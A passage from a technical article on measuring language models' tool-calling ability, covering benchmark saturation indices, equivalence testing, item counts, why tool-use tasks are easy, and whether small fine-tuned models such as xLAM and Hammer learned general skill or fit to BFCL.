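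A harder test does not necessarily discriminate better between models. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) gives evidence of this from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of school and university subjects. College mathematics and abstract algebra were among the harder subjects for the models in the analysis, but their questions had some of the lowest discrimination values. Questions in high-school psychology and government had some of the highest. Difficulty and discrimination also vary widely within a single benchmark. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) analyzed the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. It estimated difficulties from −2.06 to 5.67 and discrimination values from zero to 5, the maximum the analysis allowed.

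Two assumptions limit how far the model applies to tool use. It reduces ability to a single number, but choosing a function, filling in its arguments and declining an unsuitable request are at least partly separate skills. It also has no term for guessing, although a language model that picks blindly from four functions is right a quarter of the time. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) uses a common extension that adds a third parameter for guessing. Wang is more sceptical and cites earlier studies in which item response theory did not work well for language models. He suspects that their answers vary too much from run to run to give a reliable signal about a single item. The theory still explains why near-perfect scores are so uninformative. All the Qwen models named the right function on at least 98% of BFCL's expert-written requests,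 so these items must be far too easy to rank them on that skill.

### An index of saturation

Akhtar and colleagues turned their definition of saturation into a number that anyone can calculate from a leaderboard. It starts from the best score, s₁, and the k-th best, s_k, with k = 5 by default:

```
n_eff = n^α                                     (default α = 0.5)
SE    = √( s₁(1−s₁)/n_eff + s_k(1−s_k)/n_eff )
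R     = (s₁ − s_k) / SE
S     = exp(−R²)
```

The middle two lines give the unpaired standard error and the gap measured in standard errors. The last line converts the result to a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means the top models are exactly tied. Akhtar and colleagues describe values of at least 0.7 as high and at least 0.9 as very high.

The first step is the unusual one. With α = 0.5, the formula replaces the number of items with its square root, so a benchmark with 10,000 items counts as if it had 100. Akhtar and colleagues did this because their benchmarks range from a few dozen to several hundred thousand items, and the largest would otherwise almost never count as saturated. For scores of 92% and 90% on 400 items, changing α from 0.5 to 1 lowers S from 0.95 (very high saturation) to 0.38 (moderate). The default α = 0.5 gives n_eff = 20, a standard error of 9 points and R = 0.22, while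 α = 1 gives the ordinary standard error of 2 points.

The index is just as sensitive to α on real benchmarks. On MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, and the index is 0.92 with α = 0.5. With α = 1 it would be about 0.14, in the low range, even though the gap is only 1.4 standard errors, which is not significant. On Humanity's Last Exam, 11.4 points separate the first model from the fifth. That is almost nine ordinary standard errors, but only 1.2 as the index calculates them. When Akhtar and colleagues changed α from 0.5 to 1, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, but their order hardly changed (the rank correlation was 0.92). The index is therefore better for ranking benchmarks than for deciding whether any one of them is saturated.

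The formula also can't distinguish saturation from stagnation, because Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score instead of a separate estimate of the benchmark's maximum. LiveBench, whose top models score 79%, gets a value of 0.99, which is higher than the value for MATH-500, whose top models score 99%.

With these defaults, 29 of the 60 text benchmarks they studied had high or very high saturation. The sample includes τ-bench, which tests agents that use tools while talking to simulated customers, but not BFCL, MetaTool or ToolLLM. Saturation rose with a benchmark's age and fell with the size of its test set, and these were the most consistent predictors in a regression on all the benchmark properties together. The effect of age is modest. About 43% of the benchmarks released within the past two years were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, and this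 trend was not statistically significant on its own. The effect of size is partly built into the index, because adding items reduces the standard error, which lowers S for the same gap.

Private test sets, which developers can't see or train on, gave no clear protection against saturation, but the study had only 4 private benchmarks and 56 public ones, so it could have missed a considerable benefit. Multiple-choice benchmarks were about as saturated as open-ended ones, with roughly 30 benchmarks in each group. Benchmarks written by experts did seem to resist saturation better than others of similar age.

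Akhtar and colleagues built the index to compare the top five models, which are usually close in ability. It can be misleading when used to compare a small model with a large one. If s₁ and s_k are the scores of Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-3B on BFCL's user-contributed requests, S is 0.88, which counts as high saturation, even though the gap is significant by the ordinary formula. A benchmark that is useless for ranking the best models can also still separate weaker ones, as MATH-500 does. In *Benchmark^2*, Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran it on 11 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, and the scores ranged from 49% to 87%.

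Qian and colleagues propose a discriminability score that covers a range of model sizes. It divides the standard deviation of the models' scores by their mean, then multiplies the result by the square root of the share of model pairs more than 2 points apart. They consider values above 0.4 good and values below 0.2 poor. MATH-500 gets 0.16, and ARC, a set of school science questions, gets 0.11 even though its scores run from 56% to 95%. Dividing by the mean explains much of this, because it penalises benchmarks with high scores. The fixed 2-point threshold also doesn't account for the number of items. AIME 2024, which ranks third of the 15 benchmarks, has only 30 problems, so one lucky answer raises a model's score by more than 3 points.

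### "No significant difference" does not mean "equal"

On a ten-item test, almost no two models would differ significantly, however unequal they were, so a result of "no significant difference" may mean only that the test was too small. To show that two models are practically equal, a researcher has to rule out every difference large enough to matter.

An equivalence test can show that the gap between two models' scores is too small to matter. The researcher first chooses a margin, the largest gap that would be unimportant in practice, and should do so before seeing any results. Two one-sided tests then check whether the data rule out that model A is better by the margin or more, and whether they rule out that it is worse by the margin or more. If both succeed at the 5% level, the models count as equivalent within that margin. This amounts to checking whether the 90% confidence interval for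 the gap lies entirely inside the margin.

The same pair of scores, 92% and 90%, can lead to three different conclusions, depending on the number of items. The table uses the unpaired formula and a margin of 5 points either way.

| Items | 95% interval for the gap | 90% interval for the gap | Significantly different? | Equivalent within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | −3.6 to 7.6 | −2.7 to 6.7 | No | Not shown |
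| 1,000 | −0.5 to 4.5 | −0.1 to 4.1 | No | Yes |
| 5,000 | 0.9 to 3.1 | 1.1 to 2.9 | Yes | Yes |

A gap can be both real and too small to matter, as in the last row. In *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, twelve models did equally well in the two languages within a margin of 10 points. Four of them still showed a significant difference, of at most 4.8 points.

A claim that two models are equivalent is only as good as the reasons for its margin, and a margin of 10 points would be far too generous for comparing tool-calling models. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used 5 points to compare eight models clustered at the top of its deviation scale, because 30 to 48 points separated them from a group of more faithful models. It also planned checks at 3 and 7 points. For tool calling, a company could set the margin by working out how many extra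 failed calls it would accept in exchange for a cheaper model, given what each failure costs.

The near-tie that Arora and colleagues found on BFCL, with 360 correct answers out of 400 for Qwen2.5-7B and 361 for Qwen2.5-14B, shows what a margin adds. The 90% interval for the gap runs from about −3.2 to 3.7 points. These 400 requests are therefore enough to show that the models are equivalent within 5 points, but not within 2, even though the scores are only a quarter of a point apart. (A paired test might do better, depending on how often the two models disagree.)

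Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, works out how many items an equivalence test needs. He studied compressed models, which store the same weights with less numerical precision, and the developers of such models often claim that they perform as well as the originals. If the true gap is zero and the test should succeed 80% of the time, the number of items for a margin m is:

```
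n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × d / m²
```

In 1,707 comparisons from public records, the median d, the share of items on which the two models disagree, was 12%. At that rate, a comparison needs about 1,855 items for a margin of 2 points and four times as many for a margin of 1 point. A small model and a large one probably disagree more often than a model and its compressed copy, so comparing them would take even more items.

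In roughly 70 to 80% of those comparisons, the test was too small to show either a difference or equivalence within 2 points. Singh also checked 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and none was based on a margin set in advance.

Two models with equal scores can also differ on many individual items. In 145 of the 1,707 comparisons, the two models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different items right. In the most extreme case, they differed on 34% of the items, with each model right on half of those. Someone who replaces a large tool-calling model with a small one that has the same score may therefore find that some requests that used to work now fail.

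### The smallest gap a short test can detect

Running a full benchmark can be slow and expensive, so researchers often use only part of it. *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) uses the results of several hundred models on four general benchmarks to test how often a small subset of the items puts two models in the same order as the full benchmark. It defines the minimum detectable accuracy difference as the smallest gap on the full benchmark at which the subset gives the same order at least 80% of the time.

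With 10 random items from MMLU, two models had to be 20 points apart to be ordered reliably. Selecting the items carefully helped, but even the best method could not reliably order models less than 3 points apart on MMLU or 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro, a harder version. With about 250 items, every method needed a gap of only 2 points or less, and random selection did about as well as the more elaborate methods.

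This standard is much easier to meet than statistical significance, because a subset only has to put the right model first, by any margin, in four cases out of five. That requires a true gap of about 0.84 standard errors, compared with 2.8 for an 80% chance of a significant result. The subset is also judged against the full benchmark's ranking, which is itself partly luck. In Miller's example, which is closer to what a convincing comparison needs, detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 items under fairly favourable assumptions. He suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000.

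Models of the same size are especially hard to rank because their scores are so close. Yauney and colleagues compared 32 instruction-tuned models with 8 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro. With 25 items, no method could reliably order models less than 5 points apart, and 51% of the pairs were within 5 points. With 1,000 items, most methods could reliably order models 2 points apart, but 21% of the pairs were closer still. Tool-use results often rest on far fewer than 1,000 items, especially when researchers break them down by category. Two of BFCL's categories of user-contributed requests contain only 40 requests in total, so a tie on either is almost no evidence that the models are equally good.

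## Why many of the tasks are easy for every model

On BFCL's expert-written requests, even a Qwen model with half a billion parameters names the right function 98.3% of the time. As the item response model shows, items this easy can't be used to rank models. Four features could make these tests so easy: the model chooses from a short list, the task takes only a step or two, the request repeats wording from the function's description, and most of the output is predictable. All four probably contribute, but each explanation fails to fit some results.

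### Choosing from a short list

With three functions to choose from, as in the Palo Alto example, a model can choose correctly without knowing much about tools, because it only has to sort requests into weather, air quality and restaurants. Guessing also works fairly often. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used BFCL requests with an average of 4.2 functions each, where a blind guess would be right about 29% of the time. That is better than one in 4.2 because some of the lists are shorter. ShortcutsBench offers four to six APIs when the task needs only one.

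Chatbot developers call this kind of sorting intent classification. In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026) tested 41 open models with between 135 million and 9 billion parameters on this task. Each prompt listed the possible classes and gave one request to sort. The table shows the models' average accuracy on eight sets of requests.

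| Set | Classes | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SNIPS (home assistant) | 7 | 80.7% |
| Curekart (health supplements shop) | 20 | 36.4% |
| Sofmattress (mattress shop) | 20 | 37.8% |
| Powerplay11 (fantasy cricket) | 53 | 29.9% |
| MASSIVE (voice assistant) | 60 | 43.2% |
| Banking77 (retail bank) | 77 | 38.8% |
| MTOP (Facebook's assistant) | 117 | 34.8% |
| CLINC150 (general assistant) | 150 | 46.8% |

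On SNIPS, 32 of the 41 models passed 80%. BLOOM-7B, an older model, got 91.4% on SNIPS but only about 21% on the combined score for all eight sets. No model passed 80% on any of the six sets with 20 to 117 classes.

A very short list of classes can make a poor model look good. Among longer lists, the number of classes explains little. CLINC150 has the most classes and the second-highest average, well above the two shops with 20 classes each. Whether the classes overlap seems to matter more. On MASSIVE, the most common error for 21 of the 41 models was to mistake a request to play music for a question about music.

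*Mem2ActBench* (2026), a test of how agents use long-term memory, shows the same thing with functions. When only the right function was available, selection accuracy was 94.5%. Adding four randomly chosen functions barely changed it (93.5%), but adding the four most similar to the right one cut it to 69.75%. Choosing among five similar functions can therefore be much harder than choosing from a long list of unrelated ones.

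Wu and colleagues also measured how much of the choice needs a language model. They used a small text encoder, a program that can't write a function call but turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It compared each request with a few example requests for every candidate function, or with the function's description where BFCL had no other example, and picked the closest match. On BFCL it found the right function for 81 to 87% of requests, depending on the sample, compared with 90 to 95% for three chat models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. On MetaTool's hardest kind of list, with ten similar tools, it got 75%, and three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters got 71 to 75%. The encoder had an advantage because the models didn't see the example requests. Even so, if matching by meaning finds the right tool this often, it isn't surprising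 that a 3B model does well.

Those MetaTool scores are far below the 88 to 93% that Shen and colleagues' five models reached, probably because the lists or prompts differed. Chen, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce 33 tool-use benchmarks in *ToLeaP* but left out MetaTool because they could not find its evaluation code or gold labels. Published MetaTool scores may therefore come from quite different tests.

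### Longer lists

If short function lists cause the ties, longer ones should break them. In *LongFuncEval*, Kate, Pedapati and colleagues (2025) tested this with 858 single-turn BFCL requests. They kept each request and its correct function, then added random functions from elsewhere in BFCL until the prompt reached a set length. The prompts ranged from about 49 functions to about 741. They also varied the correct function's position in the list. The table gives each model's best and worst whole-call accuracy on the requests that originally came with several functions.

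| Model | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86% | 7% |
| ToolACE-8B | 94% | 25% |
| QwQ-32B | 92% | 47% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 95% | 20% |
| Mistral-large | 94% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 78% |

ToolACE-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained for tool calling, ties with GPT-4o on their best scores and trails by 53 points on their worst. This looks like strong support for the short-list explanation. (Kate and colleagues tested GPT-4o on fewer combinations of length and position to save money, which gave it fewer chances of a bad score, but they did include the longest lists.)

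But the other rows don't follow model size. Llama-3.1-70B falls below ToolACE-8B, and Mistral-large, which is much larger than either 8B model, falls to zero. At 120,000 tokens, Mistral-large became wordy and invented function names. These errors have little to do with telling one function from another. The longest lists mostly test whether a model still works properly with a book-length prompt, and GPT-4o was much better at that than the open models.

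Caldeira (2026) ran a similar test with 200 BFCL requests in *Improve SLM tool calling without post-training*. He gave each model either all 443 functions from that part of the benchmark or about ten that a search step had selected, and counted how often the model named the right function.

| Model | Ten retrieved functions | All 443 functions | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91.0% | 79.0% | 12.0 |
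| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.0% | 6.0% | 86.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.0% | 40.0% | 47.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 84.5% | 2.5% | 82.0 |

The 8B and 70B Llamas tie when given ten functions but are 73 points apart when given 443. With the full list, the small Llamas usually produced no valid call because they could not handle the 60,000 tokens of descriptions. They rarely called the wrong function. Most of Qwen2.5 7B's errors, however, were calls to the wrong function, so the longer list made choosing a function harder for at least that model.

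The evidence from lists of moderate length is weaker. In *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* (2026), the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B fell from 67.7% to 50.8% as the list grew from 15 tools to 120, but the paper included no large model for comparison. *HumanMCP* (2026) tested three inexpensive models on tools offered through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to software. As the list grew from 10 tools to 100, each model's score fell by about 10 points, to between 88.2% and 88.6%. The longer list made the test harder but did not separate the models. Since all three are light models, they may be equally good.

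The small gap between GPT-4o mini and the much stronger GPT-5 in *JTPRO* (2026) is harder to explain. With 500 functions and ordinary prompts, GPT-4o mini got 60.0% of its calls completely right and GPT-5 got 62.7%. With 1,000 functions, the scores were 58.2% and 62.4%. GPT-5 had a larger lead in choosing the right function, at about 9 points with 500 functions and 7 with 1,000. Both models were far from a perfect score, possibly because several functions in such a large pool suit the same request but only one counts as correct, which would lower every model's score.

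### Tasks that take only a few steps

Requests in most of the older benchmarks take very little work. Shen and colleagues calculated the average number of actions per task in each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Average actions per task |
|---|---|
| MetaTool | 1.02 |
| API-Bank | 2.2 |
| ToolLLM | 4.0 |
| ToolBench | 5.9 |
| ShortcutsBench | 21.62 |

The MetaTool figure agrees with a count by Kim and colleagues, who found that only 497 of the benchmark's 21,047 requests take more than one step.

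Short tasks hide differences because errors have no chance to add up. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and one wrong step ruins the task. The chance of completing a task of n steps is then:

```
P(success) = pⁿ
```

For two models that get 98% and 95% of single steps right, this gives:

| Steps | 98% per step | 95% per step | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
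| 1 | 98% | 95% | 3 |
| 4 | 92% | 81% | 11 |
| 6 | 89% | 74% | 15 |
| 20 | 67% | 36% | 31 |
| 100 | 13% | 1% | 13 |

The gap is widest at about 30 steps, then shrinks because both models fail nearly everything. By the unpaired formula for the standard error, a benchmark needs about 290 tasks for the expected 3-point gap on single steps to reach significance, but fewer than 20 for the 31-point gap on 20-step tasks. Chaining steps together makes the difference much easier to see, but it doesn't save the benchmark builder any work, because those longer tasks contain nearly 400 steps in total.

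The steps in a real task aren't independent, so a model that gets each step right with probability p won't necessarily complete n steps with probability pⁿ. A model that notices a failed call may fix it, and a model that misreads a request may make several errors in the same task, so the same number of errors is spread over fewer tasks. Both effects raise the success rate above pⁿ. But later steps may be harder than earlier ones, since the model has more to keep track of.

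Errors probably don't compound in the comparison that started this discussion, which tested five cheap models on three benchmarks. When Shen and colleagues score a model on ShortcutsBench, they ask it for one action at a time and supply all the correct earlier actions, whatever the model chose before, so that a single mistake doesn't spoil the rest of the sequence. They used the same prompt on the older benchmarks and appear to have scored them the same way. If so, a ToolBench score of 94% means that the model got 94% of individual actions right, although the average task has almost six actions.

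To estimate the scores if errors compounded, we can raise each ToolBench score to the power of 5.9, the average number of steps in a task. This gives 71% for Qwen2.5-7B, 68% for Llama-3-8B, 59% for Qwen2.5-3B, 53% for GPT-4o-mini and 26% for Llama-3.2-3B. Without Llama-3.2-3B, the range grows from 4.4 points to 17. The estimate is crude because it assumes that steps are independent and that every task has the average length, but it suggests that much of the apparent tie comes from scoring steps separately.

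All five models score 5 to 15 points higher on ToolBench than on ToolLLM, even though ToolBench has longer sequences, so length can't explain the difference. If a harness supplies the correct history, scores depend on how hard each choice is, and ToolLLM's choices are probably harder. Many of its marketplace services do nearly the same thing, while ToolBench's functions belong to eight quite different applications. ToolLLM's reference sequences are also less reliable. Kim and colleagues report that about 40% of its queries end up "unsolvable" because the model that searched for solutions never produced a valid one.

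ShortcutsBench can't isolate the effect of task length. For every API in the correct sequence, the harness adds three to five others, up to a total of 20. Longer tasks therefore usually come with longer lists of APIs, and either could cause a fall in accuracy.

Tasks with more steps are generally harder. Across 24 models in *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), average accuracy was 39% on tasks that needed one or two tools, 23% on three or four, and 13% on five or more. But the models didn't rank in order of size on the harder tasks. The two largest scored highest, while a 4B model beat every 7B and 8B model.

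### Requests that echo the description

Many benchmark builders start with a function and ask a language model to write a request for it. Given `get_air_quality(city, day)` and its description, "Air-quality index for a city on a given day", a model might well write "What will the air-quality index be in Palo Alto tomorrow?" The request repeats the words of the description, so it is easy to match the two. It also supplies both arguments, because the model that wrote it knew which ones the function needed. A person with asthma would be more likely to ask "Can I go for a run tomorrow?" To answer that, a model has to connect running with air quality and notice that it doesn't know the city.

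In ShortcutsBench, too, filling in arguments is mostly copying, although the workflows come from real users. Shen and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the requests, and their prompt told it to include all the required parameters and work them naturally into the question. This was reasonable, because a test of argument filling is unfair if the values are missing. People judged that 94 of 100 sample requests met the criteria.

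Wu and colleagues used a text encoder to measure how closely MetaTool's requests resemble tool descriptions. Among ten similar tools, the description closest to the request belonged to the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. When the encoder used example requests to choose a tool, it was right 98% of the time on the third of requests where the correct description stood out most, and 52% on the third where it stood out least.

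That doesn't prove the wording leaked, because a request for a weather forecast will resemble the description of a forecasting tool no matter who wrote it. To tell leakage from ordinary relevance, a researcher would have to reword the requests or rename the functions while keeping everything else the same.

*Folding Pooled Usage Examples into the Tool Index Lowers Retrieval* (2026) reports a renaming test of this kind on StableToolBench, a more stable version of the ToolLLM collection. It replaced every function name with a meaningless one and hid the names wherever the descriptions, usage examples or requests mentioned them. There were 3,220 such mentions in the descriptions but only six in the requests, so requests in that benchmark rarely leak function names verbatim, although they could still share other words with the descriptions. The test covered the search step that finds candidate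 tools, so it does not show whether renaming would hurt small models more than large ones.

BFCL may be more exposed because, as Caldeira points out, its function names and descriptions often share wording with the requests, such as `math.gcd` and "greatest common divisor". In his tests, a plain keyword search found the right functions about as well as a search by meaning. He warns against expecting the same result in a company, where a tool might be called `sync_records` and an employee might ask to "nudge the KYC file after the refresh". *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) cites work by Guo and colleagues, who found that rewriting tool descriptions can make agents much more reliable, especially when the list of tools is long.

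On BFCL's expert-written requests, the 14B Qwen2.5 model leads the 0.5B model by 1 point in naming the right function. On the requests that users contributed, it leads by 9.5 points. The leakage explanation predicts this difference, but the comparison is rough because the users also contributed messier functions, so the wording of the requests can't account for the whole difference.

HumanMCP's requests are meant to sound like real people, but Gemini 2.0 Flash, a lightweight model from Google, still chose the right tool from a list of ten 98.4% of the time. This suggests that natural wording alone doesn't make selection hard. Wording probably matters only when the list contains another tool the user might have meant.

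### A predictable output format

A function call is a very regular piece of text. Shi and colleagues used this to speed up tool calling, and they divide the tokens of a call into three kinds. In the call for tomorrow's weather in Palo Alto, the kinds are:

| Kind of token | In the Palo Alto call | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Brackets, colons, commas | Fixed by the format |
| Keys | "name", "arguments", "city", "day" | The format and the function's description |
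| Values | "get_weather", "Palo Alto", "tomorrow" | The model has to work them out |

Any model that has learned the format, whatever its size, gets the first two kinds right almost automatically, so two such models can differ only in the values. In this example, the values also take little thought, because the model can copy the function's name from the list and the city and day from the request. The spreadsheet task from Xu and colleagues is harder because the model has to work out that the price of beef is in cell C2.

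Shi and colleagues' system, SimpleTool, replaces the predictable parts of a tool call with special markers, then writes the function's name and each argument in parallel streams. An ordinary call has on average 4.7 times as many tokens as the longest stream. That ratio overstates how predictable calls are, because splitting up the arguments would shorten the longest stream even if none of the tokens were predictable.

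The separate streams hardly affect accuracy, which is a more telling result. Shi and colleagues retrained the Qwen models to write each argument without seeing the others, and on BFCL's expert-written requests every model stayed within 2.5 points of its original score. The retraining may have made up for some losses, but the arguments in these requests still seem largely independent, so a model can fill in each one separately. Shi and colleagues note that this wouldn't work for arguments like a file path and a line number, because the line number makes sense only with the path.

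Some researchers count function names among the tokens that require reasoning. But on BFCL's expert-written requests, their models of every size almost always choose the right name, so the models differ in how well they reason about the argument values.

Even predictable text can be hard for a model to produce. In *MCP-GRANITE Benchmark* (2026), where models discover the available tools while they work, Llama 3.2 with 3.2 billion parameters made no errors of this kind. GPT-OSS, with 20.9 billion parameters in total but only about 3.6 billion active at a time, had an error rate of 55.6%, mostly from malformed calls. xLAM-2, a model built for function calling, had a rate of 52.8%, though the version tested was heavily compressed. The models differed widely in how well they handled the format, but the differences had little to do with size or general ability.

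*Natural Language Tools* (2025) gives another reason for doubt. It let models name the tools they wanted in ordinary language instead of a structured call, and accuracy rose from 69.1% to 87.5%. This suggests that the structured format had been lowering accuracy, though the method also makes tool selection a separate step, which may account for some of the gain. The format also seems to have been a problem for Caldeira's small Llamas, which stopped producing valid calls when the prompt became very long. A regular format evens out scores only among models that have learned it thoroughly and can follow it under the conditions of the test.

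### Hand-made and generated requests

How easy a task is seems to depend less on who wrote the request than on what the task requires. A model that writes requests from descriptions tends to produce easy ones, but hand-written requests can also fail to separate models. The BFCL requests on which a 0.5B model almost always names the right function came from experts, and GPT-4o and two 8B models all scored around 50% on API-Bank's hand-made test set. GPT-4o wrote the requests for ShortcutsBench, yet the benchmark's longer tasks are difficult even for strong models.

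Akhtar and colleagues found that expert-written benchmarks stayed useful longer, but most fully synthetic ones are too new for a fair comparison. Their study therefore can't show that generated requests stop being useful sooner.

Low cost is a good reason to generate test items. In the earlier example from item response theory, separating two models took about 280 very easy items or 30 well-matched ones. Even if all the generated items were very easy and all the hand-made ones were well matched, the generated test would cost $28 at API-Bank's prices, compared with $240 for the hand-made test. These figures leave out the cost of checking the items. Checking matters because adding more items doesn't correct a systematic mistake in the gold answers.

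Such mistakes are common in tool-use benchmarks. Chen and colleagues examined more than 3,000 failures by 41 models and traced at least 10% of them to errors in the benchmarks. At that rate, a model that scores 90% would fail about one request in a hundred because of benchmark errors. This is too few to explain why models tie at 90%, but enough to hide a real difference between two models that both score 98%.

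## Small models trained for tool calling: real skill or fit to the test

Easy requests raise every model's score, but several small models that did well on BFCL also benefited from training specifically for function calling. Such training may teach a general skill or only patterns specific to one test, and a high score alone can't show which.

### How developers train a small model to call functions

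Developers fine-tune an existing open model, which means they continue its training on examples of one task. Each example contains a request, a list of functions and the correct call. Training adjusts the model's weights to make that call more likely.

The hard part is getting tens of thousands of correct examples. For Salesforce's xLAM models, Liu and colleagues generated them with APIGen:

1. They took the marketplace APIs in the ToolLLM collection, removed those that were broken, badly documented or had no parameters, and kept 3,539. They added 134 Python functions.
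2. A program picked some functions at random, along with a few example requests and a prompt template. Some templates asked for vague or misspelled requests.
3. A large open model wrote new requests and the matching calls.
4. The three filters described earlier removed faulty examples.
5. The surviving examples joined the pool from which the program drew in later rounds.

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned two DeepSeek-Coder models, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, on the resulting set of about 60,000 examples. The larger model scored 85.7% on BFCL in June 2024, compared with 40.4% for its base model. It ranked sixth, ahead of GPT-4o at 82.9%. When they put rejected examples back into the training data, scores fell, especially for the smaller model.

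In *Robust Function-Calling for On-Device Language Models via Function Masking*, Lin, Wen and colleagues (2025) used the same 60,000 examples to train Hammer, a family of models based on Alibaba's Qwen. They added 7,500 examples from which they had removed the correct function, so that the right response was to make no call. With these, Hammer-7B declined 745 of 1,115 unsuitable requests, compared with 16 without them. Another table in the paper shows a Qwen model declining 77% without the extra examples, so the effect may be smaller than these figures suggest. The drawback was that Hammer-7B also declined 35 of 2,485 requests that it should have handled.

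### From GPT-4 in 2024 to Llama 4 in 2026

In September 2024, Hammer-7B, a model small enough to run on a phone, scored 83.92% on BFCL, almost as high as the best models on the leaderboard. Four versions of GPT-4 scored between 83.89% and 85.79% with plain prompting, and lower with OpenAI's built-in function calling.

Those models are now two years old. In the newest comparable work, *Training Small Language Models for Transferable Tool Selection*, Zhou, Magesh and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models to choose several tools for one request. The model first splits the request into steps. A keyword search then finds up to 15 candidate tools for each step, and the model picks one. The models learned this first from worked examples written by Llama-4-Maverick, a Meta model with 402 billion parameters, and then by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task repeatedly and is adjusted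 to make the attempts that earn more reward more likely.

The reward for choosing a tool is 1 if the choice is right and 0 otherwise. The reward for planning depends on how well the search works with the model's steps:

```
precision = steps that find a needed tool / all steps
recall    = (sum of 1/rank for each needed tool found) / tools needed
reward    = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
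```

Suppose a request needs two tools and the model writes three steps. The search for the first step ranks one needed tool first, the search for the second ranks the other needed tool second, and the search for the third returns nothing useful. Precision is 2/3, recall is (1 + 1/2)/2 = 0.75, and the reward is 0.71. The model loses reward for both unnecessary and vague steps.

The table shows how often each model chose exactly the right set of tools. Training used only the first collection, a part of ToolLLM called G3. For Maverick, the table gives the best result from several prompting methods.

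| Collection | Maverick | Untrained Qwen3-8B | Trained Qwen3-1.7B | Trained Qwen3-4B | Trained Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolLLM G3 | 30.6 | 20.5 | 37.6 | 40.3 | 41.5 |
| ToolLLM G2 | 20.8 | 11.2 | 23.7 | 23.5 | 25.8 |
| Gorilla | 16.0 | 8.0 | 21.2 | 19.7 | 29.9 |
| CRAFT | 47.9 | 53.4 | 67.9 | 68.2 | 69.0 |
| TaskBench | 80.6 | 55.3 | 63.1 | 72.8 | 72.8 |

On the 2,124 G3 test requests, the trained 8B model leads Maverick by almost 11 points, or more than seven standard errors. The trained models also lead on G2, which shares only about 9% of its tools with G3, and on Gorilla and CRAFT, whose tools come from other sources. If they had only memorised the G3 tools, they would not lead on these other test sets.

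Maverick leads by 7.8 points on TaskBench, and Zhou and colleagues attribute this to planning that requires domain knowledge. But the TaskBench percentages exactly match whole numbers of requests out of 103. If the test did have 103 requests, Maverick's lead is only 1.3 standard errors and could easily be chance.

The comparison favours the small models. Zhou and colleagues trained them for this task but only prompted Maverick, so the results don't show how a large model would do with the same training. They also used the same filter to clean the gold answers for both training and testing on G3, so the small models could have learned which tools the filter tends to keep. Maverick helped with that filtering but had no comparable training on the filtered answers. It also dates from April 2025 and is no longer one of the strongest models.

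*ToolSearcher* (2026) also reports large gains from reinforcement learning. On StableToolBench, Qwen2.5-7B's exact-match score rose from 4.6% to 27.8%.

### Why the scores may reflect fit to the test

xLAM's training examples look a lot like BFCL's test items. Liu and colleagues divided them into four types "inspired by" BFCL's own categories. On the BFCL requests that need several calls to several functions, the base model scored 28.5% and xLAM-7B scored 87.5%.

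Testing a model on held-out data, which developers keep out of training, would help show whether it had learned more than its examples. Kim and colleagues complain that APIGen has no clear split between training and test data, and that ToolLLM's test set is too small to represent real use. Their own experiment covered the search step. A search model trained on ToolLLM beat OpenAI's general-purpose one on three benchmarks that drew on the same marketplace, but did much worse on MetaTool, whose tools are ChatGPT plugins. Models that write calls may have the same weakness, but the experiment didn't test them.

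Lin and colleagues tested small models trained for tool calling on BFCL and other benchmarks. The BFCL column gives accuracy, and the others give F1 scores, which penalise both missing and extra parts of a call.

| Model | BFCL | API-Bank, level 1 | Tool-Alpaca | Seal-Tools | Nexus Raven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 84.7 | 84.8 | 66.7 | 94.0 | 91.6 |
| Hammer-7B | 83.9 | 85.8 | 59.9 | 91.7 | 77.4 |
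| xLAM-7B | 79.4 | 80.7 | 59.0 | 76.9 | 57.5 |

Hammer-7B is within about 2 points of GPT-4 on three of the five tests but trails it by 14 on Nexus Raven. xLAM-7B trails GPT-4 there by 34, a gap that readers would not expect from the BFCL scores alone. Its main problem was refusing to make a call, which it did on 186 of the 318 requests. Of the 141 requests for functions with five or more parameters, it got 7 right, while Hammer-7B got 77.

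BFCL's history gives a rough check on whether xLAM had been fitted to its items. The second version, released in August 2024, added the user-contributed requests, and xLAM-7B's score fell from 85.7% in June to 79.4% in September. Two large general models lost more. Claude 3 Opus fell from 87.7% to 80.9% and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 86.4% to 74.8%, although one version of GPT-4 Turbo lost less than 2 points. The new requests were harder for most models, so xLAM's fall is only weak evidence that it had been fitted to the earlier items.

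### What happens when the names change

A function's name is a useful clue to what it does, but a model can rely on it too much. If every `fetch_data` function in the training examples reads from a database, the model may call a new `fetch_data` to read from a database even when its description gives a different purpose.

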